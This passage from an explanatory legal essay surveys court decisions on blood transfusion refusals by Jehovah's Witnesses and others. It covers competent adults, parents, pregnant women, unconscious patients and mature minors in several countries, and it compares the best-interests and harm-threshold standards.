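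Seven weeks later, a Danish case showed what that discretion allows. Leif Lindholm, a Witness who took the blood thinner warfarin, went to hospital in Odense in 2014 after a serious fall. According to Law & Religion UK's *Jehovah's Witnesses and the right to refuse medical treatment*, his daughter told the staff that he refused blood and gave them his directive. He then had a hemorrhage around the brain and lost consciousness, and doctors transfused him two or three days into his stay. A Danish appeal court ruled in 2020 that this had violated his rights. The Supreme Court, in *Blood transfusion to member of Jehovah's Witnesses was legal* (2022), disagreed. Danish law makes a refusal of blood binding only if the patient has been informed about his current illness, and, as CNE.news explains in *Danish court blood transfusion to unconscious Jehovah's Witness was legal*, the court reasoned that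 an unconscious man could not make an informed decision. The European Court of Human Rights, in *Case of Lindholm and the Estate after Leif Lindholm v. Denmark* (2024), found no violation.

The Danish requirement is very close to the "informed refusal" that the Ontario judges declined to demand. Malette would probably have lost in Denmark, and Lindholm would have had a strong case in Ontario. The disagreement is about which mistake is worse. Spain's government told the European court that some patients at La Paz had changed their minds about refusing once they realized that they might die. A rule like Denmark's saves patients who would have changed their minds, and those transfused against their will can at least complain afterwards. But it also forces blood on people who would have held firm, as Pindo Mulla said she would have, and leaves them with no reliable way to prevent it. Nobody has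 measured how many patients fall into each group, and the numbers may be different now that accepting red cells no longer leads to expulsion.

On September 25, 2024, Brazil's Supreme Federal Court ruled unanimously that a competent adult Witness may refuse a transfusion for religious reasons, including through an advance directive, provided that the decision is free, informed and unequivocal. In one of the two cases, a hospital had canceled a woman's heart surgery because she would not sign a consent form for blood. In the other, a man needed joint surgery without transfusion, which was not available in his home state. The court held that the public health system must provide transfusion-free treatment where it has it, if necessary by paying for travel to another part of the country. The medical team must still agree that the procedure is feasible. This duty to provide treatment goes further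 than the rulings in Ontario and Illinois, which only stopped doctors from forcing blood on a patient.

### Parents of young children

Brooks's victory left Wright's argument about abandonment unanswered. American courts rejected most of it a generation later.

Norma Wons, a Witness with two children under 18, refused blood at a Miami hospital while bleeding from the uterus. A judge ordered a transfusion, reasoning that the children had a right to grow up with two parents. In *Public Health Trust v. Wons* (1989), the Florida Supreme Court held that this was not a strong enough reason to override her refusal. Her husband and other relatives were ready to care for the children if she died.

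New York's highest court went further in *Fosmire v. Nicoleau* (1990), holding that the right to refuse treatment does not depend on whether the patient has children. Denise Nicoleau had bled heavily after a cesarean, and a judge had authorized blood without giving her or her family a chance to object. The court pointed out that the state does not ban parents from dangerous activities just because their children might be orphaned.

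The size of the risk weakens that comparison, because few jobs or sports carry anything like the one-in-three risk of death that Carson found in severely anemic patients. A state could consistently let a parent climb mountains and object to one who takes a risk that large. The better argument concerns the means. The state could stop a climber just by restricting where she goes, but to keep Nicoleau alive it had to authorize people to put something into her body that she believed God forbids.

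The family situation was harder in *In re Dubreuil* (1993), a Florida case. Patricia Dubreuil, who had three young children, was separated from her husband when she gave birth to a fourth by cesarean and refused blood. Her husband, who was not a Witness, consented to the transfusion, and a judge authorized it because nobody had shown who would look after the four children if she died. The Florida Supreme Court ruled that the burden of proof belonged to the state. The law presumes that a surviving father will take care of his children, and the state had offered no strong evidence that this one would not. The separation also gave him no right to make her medical decisions.

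These courts understood the state's interest as making sure that somebody would care for the children. A child whose mother dies suffers a terrible loss even if the father is devoted, but the judges did not treat that loss as a reason to override her refusal. By that standard, Wright's argument about abandonment fails in his own case, because Mrs. Jones's baby had a father, who was at the hospital. The Florida judges did not rule out ordering blood for a parent whose children would have nobody else to care for them. A single parent with no relatives would therefore have the weakest claim to refuse blood in Florida, but a stronger one in New York under the reasoning in *Fosmire*.

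### Pregnant women

A pregnant woman's refusal can also endanger her fetus. In *Raleigh Fitkin-Paul Morgan Memorial Hospital v. Anderson* (1964), the New Jersey Supreme Court authorized doctors to transfuse a Witness late in pregnancy if necessary to save her or her fetus. The judges did not decide whether they could have ordered blood for her sake alone because, according to Underwood, they considered the two lives too closely connected to separate in practice. The woman had already left the hospital when they ruled.

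An Illinois appeal court reached the opposite result in *In re Fetus Brown* (1997). Darlene Brown, who was 26 and about 34 weeks pregnant, had minor surgery to remove a growth from her urethra. Relias Media's *Court supports pregnant patients' right of refusal* reports that her doctors expected her to lose no more than 100 milliliters of blood, but she lost 1,500. By the morning of the court hearing, her hemoglobin was 3.4 g/dL, according to the opinion published by the Illinois Courts, and her doctor thought she and the fetus were both in grave danger. The trial judge appointed a hospital administrator as custodian of the fetus, with power to consent to a blood transfusion for Brown. By Brown's account, the staff overpowered and sedated her to give her the transfusion. She later had a healthy baby.

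The appeal judges ruled that the order had been wrong. They accepted that the state has a substantial interest in a fetus that could survive outside the womb, but held that Illinois law did not oblige a pregnant woman to accept an invasive procedure for its sake. They counted a transfusion as invasive, though the hospital's side could argue that it is minor compared with a cesarean, which Illinois courts had already refused to force on women.

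Consistency is a strong argument for the Illinois position. The highest local court in Washington, D.C., observed in *In re A.C.* (1990), a case about a forced cesarean, that courts do not make one person undergo a significant bodily intrusion to save another's health. If a father may refuse to donate bone marrow to his dying daughter, it is hard to see why the law should give a fetus a greater claim on its mother's body. On the other hand, nobody else can act in the pregnant woman's place, the transfusion would probably save her too, and a child born with brain damage because of her refusal would be disabled for life.

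Courts have not settled whether pregnancy limits the right to refuse treatment. England's Court of Appeal held in 1998, in another cesarean case, that pregnancy does not reduce a competent woman's right to refuse. The European Court of Human Rights gave governments more latitude in *Case of C.P. v. Spain* (June 11, 2026). A Spanish judge had ordered a woman who wanted a home birth to give birth in hospital because of a high risk to her and the child. The European court found the order proportionate, noting that the police who came did not enter her home or travel in the ambulance with her. The judgment shows that the court will weigh the interests of a child about to be born against the mother's choice. It does not show that the court would accept a forced transfusion, because going to a hospital is a smaller intrusion than receiving blood that one believes God forbids.

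### When nobody knows what the patient wants

If an unconscious patient arrives with falling blood pressure, no card refusing blood and no relatives, the doctor may transfuse him at once without a court order. The transfusion is lawful even if he later turns out to be a Witness.

The Ontario judges quoted a standard American textbook for the conditions under which a doctor may treat a patient without consent. The patient must be unable to decide, and nobody with legal authority to decide for him can be available. Waiting for consent must risk death or serious injury. The treatment must also be one that a reasonable person in his position would accept, and that the patient himself probably would too. The doctor is guessing what the patient would say if he could speak, and the guess is nearly always right because almost everyone in that position would accept blood.

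Shulman could not use the emergency rule because a known refusal removes the basis for guessing that the patient would consent. If no nurse had opened Malette's purse, he would have committed no wrong by giving her the same blood, even though his medical knowledge would have been the same.

Some American courts have given doctors more freedom to transfuse despite a written refusal. In *In re Estate of Dorone* (1987), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court upheld an order to transfuse a 22-year-old Witness who had arrived unconscious after an accident and carried a card refusing blood. It held that only a conscious decision made at the time could outweigh the medical need. The Michigan Court of Appeals reasoned similarly in *Werth v. Taylor* (1991). About two months before giving birth, Cindy Werth and her husband signed a hospital form refusing blood. She bled after the delivery, and her condition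 worsened while she was under general anesthesia for a procedure to stop the bleeding. The anesthesiologist knew she was a Witness and ordered blood anyway. She sued him for battery and lost. The court held that she had refused while expecting a routine birth, not when her life was in danger, so the doctor could presume she would have consented.

That conclusion is hard to defend on the facts. Werth had recently refused blood in writing, at a hospital, for the same occasion on which she bled. Her doctors had better evidence of her wishes than Shulman had from an undated card in a purse. The Michigan judges were right that people sometimes change their minds when death is close, but the emergency rule depends on what this patient would probably have chosen, and Werth had given no sign of changing hers. In places that follow Michigan's or Denmark's approach, a Witness who wants her refusal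 respected has to give it while conscious, to a doctor who has just told her that she may die without blood.

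## When do courts override parents who refuse blood for a child?

American courts trace their power to override Witness parents to a case about selling magazines. In December 1941 Sarah Prince, a Witness in Massachusetts, took her nine-year-old niece and ward, Betty Simmons, out in the evening to offer Witness literature to passers-by. State law barred girls under 18 from selling periodicals in public places and punished adults who helped them. A court convicted Prince, who argued that this violated her religious freedom and her rights as a guardian.

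The US Supreme Court upheld the conviction in *Prince v. Massachusetts* in January 1944, more than a year before the Witnesses' leaders condemned transfusion. Writing for the majority, Rutledge (1944) accepted that "parents may be free to become martyrs themselves" but denied that they may make martyrs of their children before the children are old enough to make that choice. He added that religious freedom does not include exposing a child to "ill health or death".

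Rutledge did not need either remark to decide the case, because nobody had suggested that selling magazines threatened Betty Simmons's life. He also said that the ruling did not extend beyond its facts. Justice Frank Murphy dissented because the state had not shown that the work harmed her. The sentence about martyrs fits a child who needs blood much better than it fit Betty, and judges soon applied it in transfusion cases.

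### From magazines to blood

Cheryl Labrenz was born in Chicago in April 1951 with a disease in which the mother's antibodies destroy a baby's red cells. Within about a week her red cell count had fallen by more than half. Two doctors testified that she would die without a transfusion. A third saw a slim chance that she would live, but with permanent brain damage. A judge appointed a guardian, who consented to the transfusion, and Cheryl survived.

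Her parents appealed. The Illinois Supreme Court agreed to rule even though the transfusion was over, because the same dispute was likely to arise again. In *People v. Labrenz* (1952), it quoted the sentence about martyrs and held that a child whose parents refuse the blood she needs to live lacks proper parental care. The same court ruled for Bernice Brooks in 1965, which gave Illinois both parts of the modern rule.

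In *State v. Perricone* (1962), the parents of a baby with a heart defect objected to the word "neglect" because they loved him and had sought medical help for him. The New Jersey Supreme Court said the state could override their refusal of blood even though they cared for him well in every other respect. The court relied on *Perricone* two years later when it authorized blood for the pregnant Witness in *Raleigh Fitkin*.

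In *Jehovah's Witnesses v. King County Hospital*, Witnesses in Washington State then asked a federal court to declare that judges could not use child welfare laws to authorize transfusions. Three judges ruled against them in 1967, relying on *Prince*. The US Supreme Court affirmed in 1968 in a brief order that cited *Prince* and gave no reasoning of its own. By then, the remark about martyrs in *Prince*, a child labor case, was the settled basis for transfusing children across the country.

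### Canada and England

The Supreme Court of Canada gave more attention to the parents' side in *B. (R.) v. Children's Aid Society of Metropolitan Toronto* (1995). Sheena B. was born four weeks early in 1983. Her hemoglobin fell, and her doctors thought she might need blood to prevent heart failure. A child welfare agency obtained temporary custody, and doctors later gave her blood while examining and operating on her for suspected glaucoma, which can cause blindness.

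All nine judges upheld the custody order, but they disagreed about whether it restricted the parents' constitutional rights. Gérard La Forest, writing for four of them, held that choosing a child's medical care is part of the liberty that the Canadian constitution protects. The state may limit that liberty only through a fair procedure, in which the parents receive notice and the agency has to prove its case. He also thought the order restricted the parents' religious freedom but was justified. Other judges held that religious freedom never includes a right to deny a child necessary treatment, so the state had no restriction to justify. La Forest's view is better suited to hard cases because it gives a judge a reason to look for a less intrusive option. The Canadian courts also made the provincial government pay the parents' legal costs, even though the parents had lost.

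English judges decide these cases by the child's best interests, not by whether the parents have been neglectful, and they consider the parents' wishes only as far as they bear on those interests. In *Cardiff and Vale University Health Board v T*, MacDonald (2019) heard the case of a baby who was three and a half weeks old. His mother was a committed Witness, and her lawyers had received only short notice of the hearing. The baby had a serious congenital disorder, according to Stowe Family Law's *Court orders that child of Jehovah’s Witness should have blood transfusion* (2019), and the judge ordered the transfusion.

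Sometimes a hospital has only hours to get a court order. Mondaq's *High Court order obtained for live saving blood transfusion* describes an 11-year-old whose hemoglobin was 3.7 g/dL, when a healthy child's is at least 11.5. The consultant had not seen a lower level in a conscious child in 20 years, and thought the child needed blood within six hours. The parents and the child refused on religious grounds, and the hospital obtained an emergency order.

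In an early 1990s case about a four-year-old boy with leukemia, the English judge Mathew Thorpe considered how ordering a transfusion would affect the family. The parents' lawyer argued that the boy would be raised by parents who believed an ungodly act had prolonged his life. Thorpe expected the order to relieve their consciences, because the court would have made the decision for them. Judge Wright had assumed much the same about Jessie Jones, who then went to court to dispute it. The argument is stronger for parents, because they don't receive the transfusion themselves, but some may still feel that they failed to protect their child.

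### How a hospital gets an order

In June 2026 the High Court in Dublin considered the case of a baby whose mother objected to blood on religious grounds. The court heard that her views should receive "utmost respect" but could not prevent life-saving treatment. *Baby given blood transfusion despite mother's objections on religious grounds* (Irish Times, 2026) reports that the baby had the transfusion and was recovering well. Ireland has a well-established procedure for such cases, which Hogan's (2011) judgment in *Temple Street -v- D. & Anor* records almost hour by hour.

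Baby AB, as the judge called him, was three months old and had a severe lung infection at Christmas 2010. Doctors had to resuscitate him after he stopped breathing. His parents had agreed to certain blood products, but by nine in the evening on December 26 his hemoglobin was still falling, and the doctors concluded that he needed a transfusion. The parents refused. The hospital called the High Court's duty registrar, who reached Judge Gerard Hogan shortly after ten.

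Heavy snow had made it hard to travel around Dublin, so Hogan held the hearing in his house. It began just before one in the morning and lasted about an hour and a half. The hospital had lawyers, but the parents came in person because they had no time to find a lawyer or bring anyone from the Witnesses' hospital liaison committee. The head of intensive care testified under oath that the baby's life was in danger. Hogan asked him whether there was any alternative, and he said there was none and that the matter could not wait more than a few hours.

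The parents told Hogan that they wanted the best for their son and were delighted with his care, but could not consent. The High Court had already approved a transfusion for another of their children, and they seemed resigned to losing. Hogan found them sincere and "wholesome and upright". He still held that they had failed in their duty in the sense the Irish constitution then required, because a court judges that failure by the standards of secular society, not by the parents' beliefs.

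Irish judges now use a test from a 2021 Supreme Court case, which requires clear and convincing evidence that the parents' decision harms the child's health and welfare so much that it amounts to a failure of parental duty. The judge looks at the effect on the child rather than the parents' motives, so even a single decision by loving parents can be a failure in this legal sense. Irish Legal News' *Court authorises blood transfusion for 16-year-old pregnant Jehovah’s Witness* describes a judge applying the test in 2026 and acknowledging that parents may find it hard to hear their decision called a failure of duty.

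In Baby AB's case, the court declared that the hospital could lawfully give him blood and associated products during that illness. Hogan said the declaration gave doctors no open-ended right to transfuse him in future. His parents kept every other decision about him, and the hospital would have had to return to court if he had needed blood in a later illness.

Judges adapt such orders to the circumstances. In *Baby B*, a 2007 Irish case, a judge made the first order on Christmas Eve and adjourned so that the parents could respond. When he extended it a few days later, he said that refusing would be "brinkmanship", according to The Irish Times' *Court lets hospital give blood to baby if necessary*. That order let the hospital transfuse only if the need arose. *Court allows blood transfusion for newborn if needed*, also in The Irish Times, reports an order made before a premature birth. The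 father asked that a senior consultant be involved and that doctors consider the alternatives first. *Judge orders blood can be administered to Jehovah’s Witness girl*, from the same newspaper, describes a case in which a judge appointed a guardian to represent the girl's interests separately from her parents' and told everyone to return the following week.

Some court orders also restrict travel. When a baby with a hole in her heart needed surgery, the court barred her family from taking her out of the country. The Irish Times' *Ward of court baby well after operation* reports that a judge lifted the ban once she had recovered, allowing her to join the family in England with her Witness mother.

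In all these cases a doctor gave evidence and a judge decided. Hospitals are not the only ones who can apply to the court. In San Diego County, social workers obtained an emergency order for Angelica Niebla, a 12-year-old Witness girl, according to Bioethics Today. Doctors do not always need a judge's approval. If a child will die before anyone can reach a judge, doctors in many countries may transfuse first. In South Africa, a hospital superintendent may authorize treatment in some cases where parents unreasonably withhold consent, though the High Court can also do so, according to the health news service MedicalBrief.

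A hearing is useful even when the parents expect to lose. The doctor has to swear that nothing else will work, which is harder to say carelessly than to write in a chart. The hearing also produces a published judgment that other people can criticize. But it may not test the medical evidence well. Baby AB's parents had no medical expert of their own, and a judge at one in the morning can hardly test a specialist's opinion on intensive care.

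The medical evidence deserves that scrutiny. Hogan noted that doctors usually transfuse when hemoglobin drops below 8 g/dL. In a trial published in 2007, Jacques Lacroix and colleagues randomly assigned 637 stable children in intensive care to receive red cells when their hemoglobin fell below either 9.5 g/dL or 7 g/dL. Organ failure was no more common in the group with the lower threshold. A hospital that asked to transfuse a stable child at 7.5 g/dL would therefore have a weak case. But Baby AB was not stable, as he had already stopped breathing once and his hemoglobin was still dropping.

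The September 2026 change in doctrine should make these hearings rarer, because some parents who would have felt bound to refuse red cells for a child may now agree to them.

### When life is not at stake

In two American cases from the early 1970s, a mother agreed to an operation for her teenage son but refused the blood surgeons needed to perform it. Neither boy was in immediate danger of dying, and the courts reached opposite results.

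Kevin Sampson, who was 15, had missed years of school because of a disease that had covered much of one side of his face with a large growth. In *In re Sampson* (1970), Hugh Elwyn, a family court judge in New York, ordered surgery with transfusion. The operation was dangerous and would not cure the disease, and the surgeons thought it would be safer to wait several years, by which time Kevin could decide for himself. But Elwyn thought that waiting would do too much damage to Kevin's personality and education. New York's highest court upheld the order in 1972.

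Ricky Green, a 16-year-old who had had polio, had a spine so curved that he could not stand or walk. Doctors recommended spinal fusion and warned that without it he could become bedridden. In *In re Green* (1972), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court declined to follow *Sampson*. It held that the state's interest does not outweigh a parent's religious beliefs unless the child's life is in immediate danger. It sent the case back so that a judge could ask Ricky what he wanted, which is a matter for the law on older minors.

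The Pennsylvania judges worried that if the state could order spinal surgery, it could also order a hernia operation. They also noted that the surgery was dangerous, so it was not obvious that Ricky "required" it. But allowing courts to intervene only when a child's life is in immediate danger leaves children unprotected from many other serious harms. If Ricky had needed a safe operation to save his sight, the same rule would have let his mother refuse the blood for it. *Sampson* has the opposite weakness, because Elwyn overrode a mother to impose a risky operation when waiting would have lowered the risk.

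In both cases the doctors knew more than the mother about the surgery. The Pennsylvania court did not consider that enough to override her, and the New York judge set aside part of what the doctors had told him.

### Chemotherapy and a liver transplant

Parents have also won when doctors expected the child to die without treatment. Colin Newmark was three when doctors in Delaware diagnosed him with Burkitt's lymphoma, an aggressive cancer of the lymph system. His parents were Christian Scientists, whose church relies on prayer for healing. They had allowed surgery to clear an intestinal blockage but refused chemotherapy. His doctor gave him about a 40 percent chance of surviving with chemotherapy and expected him to die within six to eight months without it. The state asked for custody so that treatment could begin.

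In *Newmark v. Williams* (1991), the Delaware Supreme Court ruled for the parents, and Colin died soon after. The judges weighed how likely the treatment was to work against what it would do to him. The chemotherapy was extremely toxic and could itself have killed him, and he would have gone through months of it in the custody of strangers. The judges contrasted this with cases, including transfusion cases, in which the state had ordered a low-risk treatment that was very likely to succeed.

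If only survival mattered, the doctor's recommendation would have been clearly right, since a 40 percent chance is far better than almost none. The parents could win only because the judges also considered the burdens of treatment, and a doctor's skill at predicting survival does not settle how much suffering a 40 percent chance is worth to a three-year-old. Many parents would still have taken the chance, and the judges may have given too little weight to the alternative, which was almost certain death. The same diagnosis should lead to a different ruling today, because chemotherapy now cures about nine in ten children with this cancer in rich countries.

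In an even more surprising case, *Re T* (1996), England's Court of Appeal let a mother refuse a liver transplant for her son, who was about 18 months old and had a fatal liver disease. His doctors agreed that a transplant had good prospects, and that without one he would probably not live past two and a half. His mother, a health professional, refused after seeing how much he suffered from an earlier failed operation. The judges decided that a transplant against her will was not in his best interests. The family was living abroad, and she would have had to come back and look after him through years of treatment she did not believe in.

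Critics object that the judges treated the mother's reluctance as if it were a medical fact about her son. That's fair, because the court could at least have tested whether she would really have withheld her care. But the case helps explain why transfusion orders are so common. A transfusion for a bleeding child takes a few hours and requires nothing from the parents afterwards. Treatment that lasts months or years depends on their cooperation, which some families refuse. In 2013, an Ohio appeal court cleared the way for a guardian to consent to chemotherapy for Sarah Hershberger, a 10-year-old Amish girl with lymphoma. Her parents then took her away, and the guardian eventually gave up.

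### Best interests or serious harm?

Lawyers and ethicists disagree about the general rule behind these decisions. English judges apply the best interests standard, choosing the option that is best for the child overall. Under the rival harm threshold, the state may intervene only when the parents' choice risks serious harm to the child. *Sampson* is close to the best interests standard, while *Green* is close to a very strict version of the harm threshold. Both standards allow a transfusion for a baby who will die within hours without red cells, so the choice between them matters mostly in less urgent cases.

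Critics of the best interests standard say that nobody really applies it. Parents move a child to a worse school for a job, or spend money on one child that would have helped another more, and no court intervenes. If the state could override every choice that wasn't the best, it could intervene in most families. The standard also requires someone to decide what is good for the child. A Witness mother may think that obeying God matters more for her son than a longer life. Hogan wrote that a secular court could not choose between religious views, yet he gave the parents' view of their son's spiritual good no weight against his survival.

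The philosopher Loretta Kopelman answers the first criticism by reading the standard more modestly, as requiring a reasonable choice among the available options, given everyone's legitimate interests, rather than the ideal one. This reading makes the standard workable but brings it much closer to a harm threshold, since a judge would intervene only when the parents had chosen unreasonably.

Douglas Diekema, a pediatrician and ethicist, set out the best-known version of the harm threshold in *Parental refusals of medical treatment* (2004). He proposed eight conditions that should all be met before the state forces treatment on a child. They give fairly clear answers in three of the cases.

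| Condition | Baby AB, transfusion | Ricky Green, spinal surgery | Colin Newmark, chemotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal puts the child at significant risk of serious harm | Yes, death | Yes, becoming bedridden | Yes, death |
| The harm is imminent, so action cannot wait | Yes, within hours | No | Yes, within months |
| The treatment is necessary to prevent the harm | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| The treatment has proven effectiveness | Yes | Uncertain | Partly, about 40 percent |
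| The treatment is not itself seriously dangerous, and its balance of benefit and burden is much better than that of the parents' choice | Yes | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| No option more acceptable to the parents would prevent the harm | Yes | Uncertain | Yes |
| The state could intervene in all similar cases | Yes | Doubtful | Uncertain |
| Most parents would find the intervention reasonable | Yes | Uncertain | Probably |

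Only the first and last of these conditions come close to being about what the parents have done wrong. Most of the others limit what the state can do even when the parents have chosen badly. The fifth explains how Colin's parents could win even though he was dying. The sixth gives doctors a reason to try cell salvage or iron before going to court, if these would work in time.

The harm threshold also has critics. Giles Birchley, a British ethicist, argues in *Harm is all you need?* (2016) that "serious harm" is no more precise than "best interests". People who disagree about whether a short life without chemotherapy is better for a child will also disagree about whether refusing it harms him. A second problem is that a threshold only helps a judge decide whether to step in. If she does, she still has to choose a treatment, and for that she needs some idea of what is best for the child. A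 child can also be left with a clearly worse life because the harm is not quite serious enough to meet the threshold, as might have happened in *Green*.

English courts have rejected a harm threshold. In 2017 the parents of Charlie Gard, a baby with a fatal genetic disease, wanted to take him to the United States for experimental treatment. They argued that a court could stop them only if the trip risked significant harm. The Court of Appeal held that the test was Charlie's best interests, and that the trip would have risked significant harm anyway. The Irish test is nearer to a harm threshold, but it also applies to parents who want more treatment than doctors recommend. *Hospital can withhold life-sustaining treatment for critically-injured boy against wishes of parents*, in Irish Legal News, reports that the Irish Supreme Court gave great weight to medical consensus while insisting that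 judges give full value to the family's response. The court also held that parents are the main constitutional decision-makers on education and religion, but not on medical treatment.

Courts could sensibly use the harm threshold to decide whether to override the parents, and the child's best interests to decide what to do next. This would allow for ordinary imperfect parenting, and a judge who has intervened could order more than the minimum needed to avoid disaster. Judges would still have the difficult task of deciding how much harm is serious, and a rule limited to death, like Pennsylvania's, sets that level too high.

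### Parents whose objection is not religious

Parents with secular objections don't seem to do better in court than Witnesses, which suggests that courts don't override Witnesses out of dislike for their religion. In November 2026 an Irish judge, Conor Dignam, ordered potentially life-saving medication for a teenage girl with epilepsy. Her mother did not accept the diagnosis and blamed the seizures on "electromagnetic" forces, according to The Irish Times' *Judge orders potentially life-saving medication for girl against mother’s wishes* (2026). The state's child and family agency applied for the order, and the girl's father and her guardian supported it. The judge was therefore partly settling a dispute between parents, which makes the case easier than one in which both refuse.

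In a 2022 New Zealand case closer to the Witness ones, a baby needed heart surgery, and his parents accepted the operation but wanted blood only from donors who had not had a Covid vaccine. The High Court made the baby its ward for the surgery and recovery and authorized his doctors to consent to donated blood, leaving other decisions to the parents. A commentator quoted by MedicalBrief saw no material difference between this ruling and the many precedents involving Witness parents.

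Unlike Baby AB's parents, the objecting parents in these two cases disputed the medicine. All three children got the treatment, because each judge looked at what would happen to the child without it, whatever the parents' reason for refusing.

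## At what point may a teenager refuse?

A teenager who refuses blood may be speaking for herself, so a judge can't override her merely on the ground that her parents are making a martyr of her. The judge must conclude that she is too young to decide, that she doesn't understand enough, or that too much is at stake. Courts have relied on all three reasons but have not agreed on how they relate to one another.

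### A boy in England and a girl in Illinois

In September 1990 the English judge Alan Ward considered the case of E, a Witness with leukemia who was two months short of 16. Standard treatment offered him an 80 to 90 percent chance of remission but required transfusions. He and his parents refused them, so his doctors tried a weaker treatment without blood. His chances then fell to 40 or 50 percent, according to the Gresham College public lecture *Children and Consent to Medical Treatment*, and a further drop in hemoglobin could have caused a stroke, blindness or a heart attack.

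Ward found E intelligent enough to make many decisions about his own life. But he thought E had not faced how he would die, how frightened he would be or how much his family would suffer, and he ordered the transfusions. When E turned 18, he refused further transfusions and died. In *Re J (Blood Transfusion)*, another English judge, Cobb (2024), repeats the argument that persuaded Ward, that a court "should be very slow to allow an infant [minor] to martyr himself".

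In Illinois, a Witness known as E.G. was 17 when doctors diagnosed her with leukemia in February 1987. Her blood could carry only about a fifth of the normal amount of oxygen, and her doctor expected her to die within a month without transfusions. With transfusions and chemotherapy, about 80 percent of such patients went into remission, though only 20 to 25 percent survived long term. She and her mother refused blood, and a trial judge appointed a hospital lawyer to consent for her. E.G. asked the staff to sedate her before they gave her blood. By April she was strong enough to testify that she did not want to die and that the refusal was her own decision. A psychiatrist judged her to be as mature as someone between 18 and 21. The trial judge agreed that she was mature but kept the order in place and encouraged her to appeal.

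In *In re E.G.* (1989), the Illinois Supreme Court held that a mature minor may refuse even life-saving treatment. The court noted that Illinois law already made many exceptions to the age of 18. A 12-year-old could seek addiction treatment on her own, a married or pregnant minor could consent to medical care, and prosecutors could try some young offenders as adults. But a judge must find clear and convincing evidence that the minor is mature, a stricter standard than "more likely than not", and then weigh the refusal against the same four state interests that apply to adults. If E.G.'s mother had wanted the transfusions, that would also have weighed heavily against the refusal.

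The ruling came too late to affect E.G., who had already received the blood and turned 18, and the judges never decided whether she had been mature enough to refuse it. A dissenting judge in *People v. E.G.* objected that Illinois courts had no need to adopt the mature minor doctrine without legislation. *Orthopaedic Trauma Management in the Jehovah's Witness Population* notes that the law still differs between American states. In California, social workers obtained a second emergency order for Angelica Niebla when she was 15, three years after the first, according to Bioethics Today.

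### A right to say yes

English law on teenagers' consent to treatment starts from a case about contraception. Victoria Gillick wanted to stop doctors from advising girls under 16 about it without their parents' knowledge. In 1985 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled against her, holding that a child under 16 can consent to treatment if she understands well enough what it involves. Lawyers call such a child *Gillick* competent. The test depends on understanding rather than age, and doctors have to apply it afresh to each decision, as *When can the Child Speak for Herself?* explains. A 1969 statute lets patients aged 16 and 17 consent.

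Neither rule includes a matching right to refuse. The Court of Appeal said so in the early 1990s, in cases about a 15-year-old with a psychiatric illness and a 16-year-old with anorexia. One of the judges, John Donaldson, compared consent to a flak jacket that protects the doctor from being sued. The doctor needs only one, and can get it from a competent minor, a parent or a court. A 16-year-old's parents can't veto an operation she agrees to, but they or a court can consent to one she refuses. In practice, English hospitals usually ask a judge before they override a competent teenager on something serious.

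If E had wanted the blood and only his parents had objected, for example, it is hard to imagine Ward asking whether E had faced how he would die without it.

### A.C. and the sliding scale

The Supreme Court of Canada made the fullest attempt to combine respect for a minor's maturity with protection in *A.C. v. Manitoba (Director of Child and Family Services)* (2009). In April 2006, a Witness aged 14 years and 10 months entered a Winnipeg hospital with internal bleeding from Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the gut. Some months earlier, she had signed a directive refusing blood under any circumstances. Psychiatrists assessed her briefly that night and thought she understood her illness and what might happen if she refused blood. Her doctor believed the bleeding put her health, and perhaps her life, in immediate danger.

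Manitoba's child welfare agency took A.C. into its care and asked a judge to authorize blood. Under the province's statute, a court could not order treatment for a patient of 16 or over without her consent unless she failed to understand the decision or its consequences. For anyone younger, a judge could order any treatment that was in the child's best interests. The judge assumed that A.C. had capacity, decided that this made no difference at her age and ordered the transfusion. She recovered, and argued on appeal that the statute violated her rights to liberty, religious freedom and equal treatment regardless of age.

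She lost by six votes to one. Rosalie Abella, writing for four of the seven judges, upheld the statute but changed how courts must read it. The more maturity and independence a child shows, the more weight her views must carry in deciding what is best for her. The more dangerous her choice, the more closely the judge must examine whether she is really mature. Abella told judges to consider:

- the treatment, with its purpose, risks and benefits
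- whether the child can understand the information and foresee the consequences
- whether her views are stable and reflect her deepest values
- how her family, social ties and way of life affect her ability to judge independently
- any emotional or psychiatric problems, and the effects of the illness itself

Judges may also hear from adults who know her. If the judge is then persuaded that she is mature enough, her views "ought to be respected". Abella reasoned that the statute was therefore not arbitrary, because a child under 16 could prove her maturity, and not discriminatory, because the outcome depended on maturity rather than age. Abella left the final decision with the court because maturity is so hard to define and recognize. The other two judges in the majority thought the province was entitled to draw a line at 16 and leave decisions about younger patients to a judge.

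Ian Binnie dissented. He accepted the presumption that a 14-year-old can't make such a decision, but he thought she must be allowed to prove that she can, and that her decision must then stand. The state may control the treatment of immature children because they need protection, and in his view that reason no longer applies once a child has shown that she doesn't need it. Under Abella's reading, the judge would still decide what was best for a girl who had proved she could make the decision. Binnie added that constitutional freedoms would be pointless if they protected only choices that most people consider wise.

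Binnie was right that a finding of maturity has little value if a judge can then set it aside. Abella came close to agreeing, since she accepted that some children would be so convincingly mature that their wishes would decide the outcome. The majority never had to say whether A.C. was such a child, because the first judge had treated her maturity as irrelevant. She was about 18 by the time she won the right to have a court consider it.

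### Competent and overruled

Outside Canada, judges have often overridden a teenager's refusal even after finding the teenager competent. End of Life Law in Australia describes *Minister for Health v AS*, a 2004 case in which a 15-year-old Witness with a form of Burkitt's lymphoma agreed to chemotherapy but refused the blood he would probably need to survive its side effects. The court accepted that he was *Gillick* competent but still authorized the transfusions.

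A Sydney court did the same in 2013 for X, a 17-year-old with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymph system. According to Watson (2013), in *The Sydney Children's Hospital Network v X*, the hospital asked for authority to give him blood and platelets whenever it believed he needed them to prevent serious damage to his health. The judge called X mature and highly intelligent but considered the sanctity of life more important. X appealed and lost, less than four months before his 18th birthday. The appeal judge John Basten reasoned that the state had an interest in keeping X alive until he turned 18, when he could decide for himself.

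In 2021, the English Court of Appeal heard the cases of two teenagers who had been unlikely to need blood. E, a 16-year-old girl unrelated to the boy in the 1990 case, had appendicitis. Her chance of a hemorrhage requiring blood was between one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, according to *The Inherent Jurisdiction and Serious Medical Treatment* (Patel, Gardner and Kelly, 2022). F, who was 17 and a half, had torn his spleen in a motorcycle crash. Judges had authorized transfusions for both in case of an emergency, but none arose. E and F argued on appeal that a court should presume in favor of a competent teenager's decision, especially when the risk is remote.

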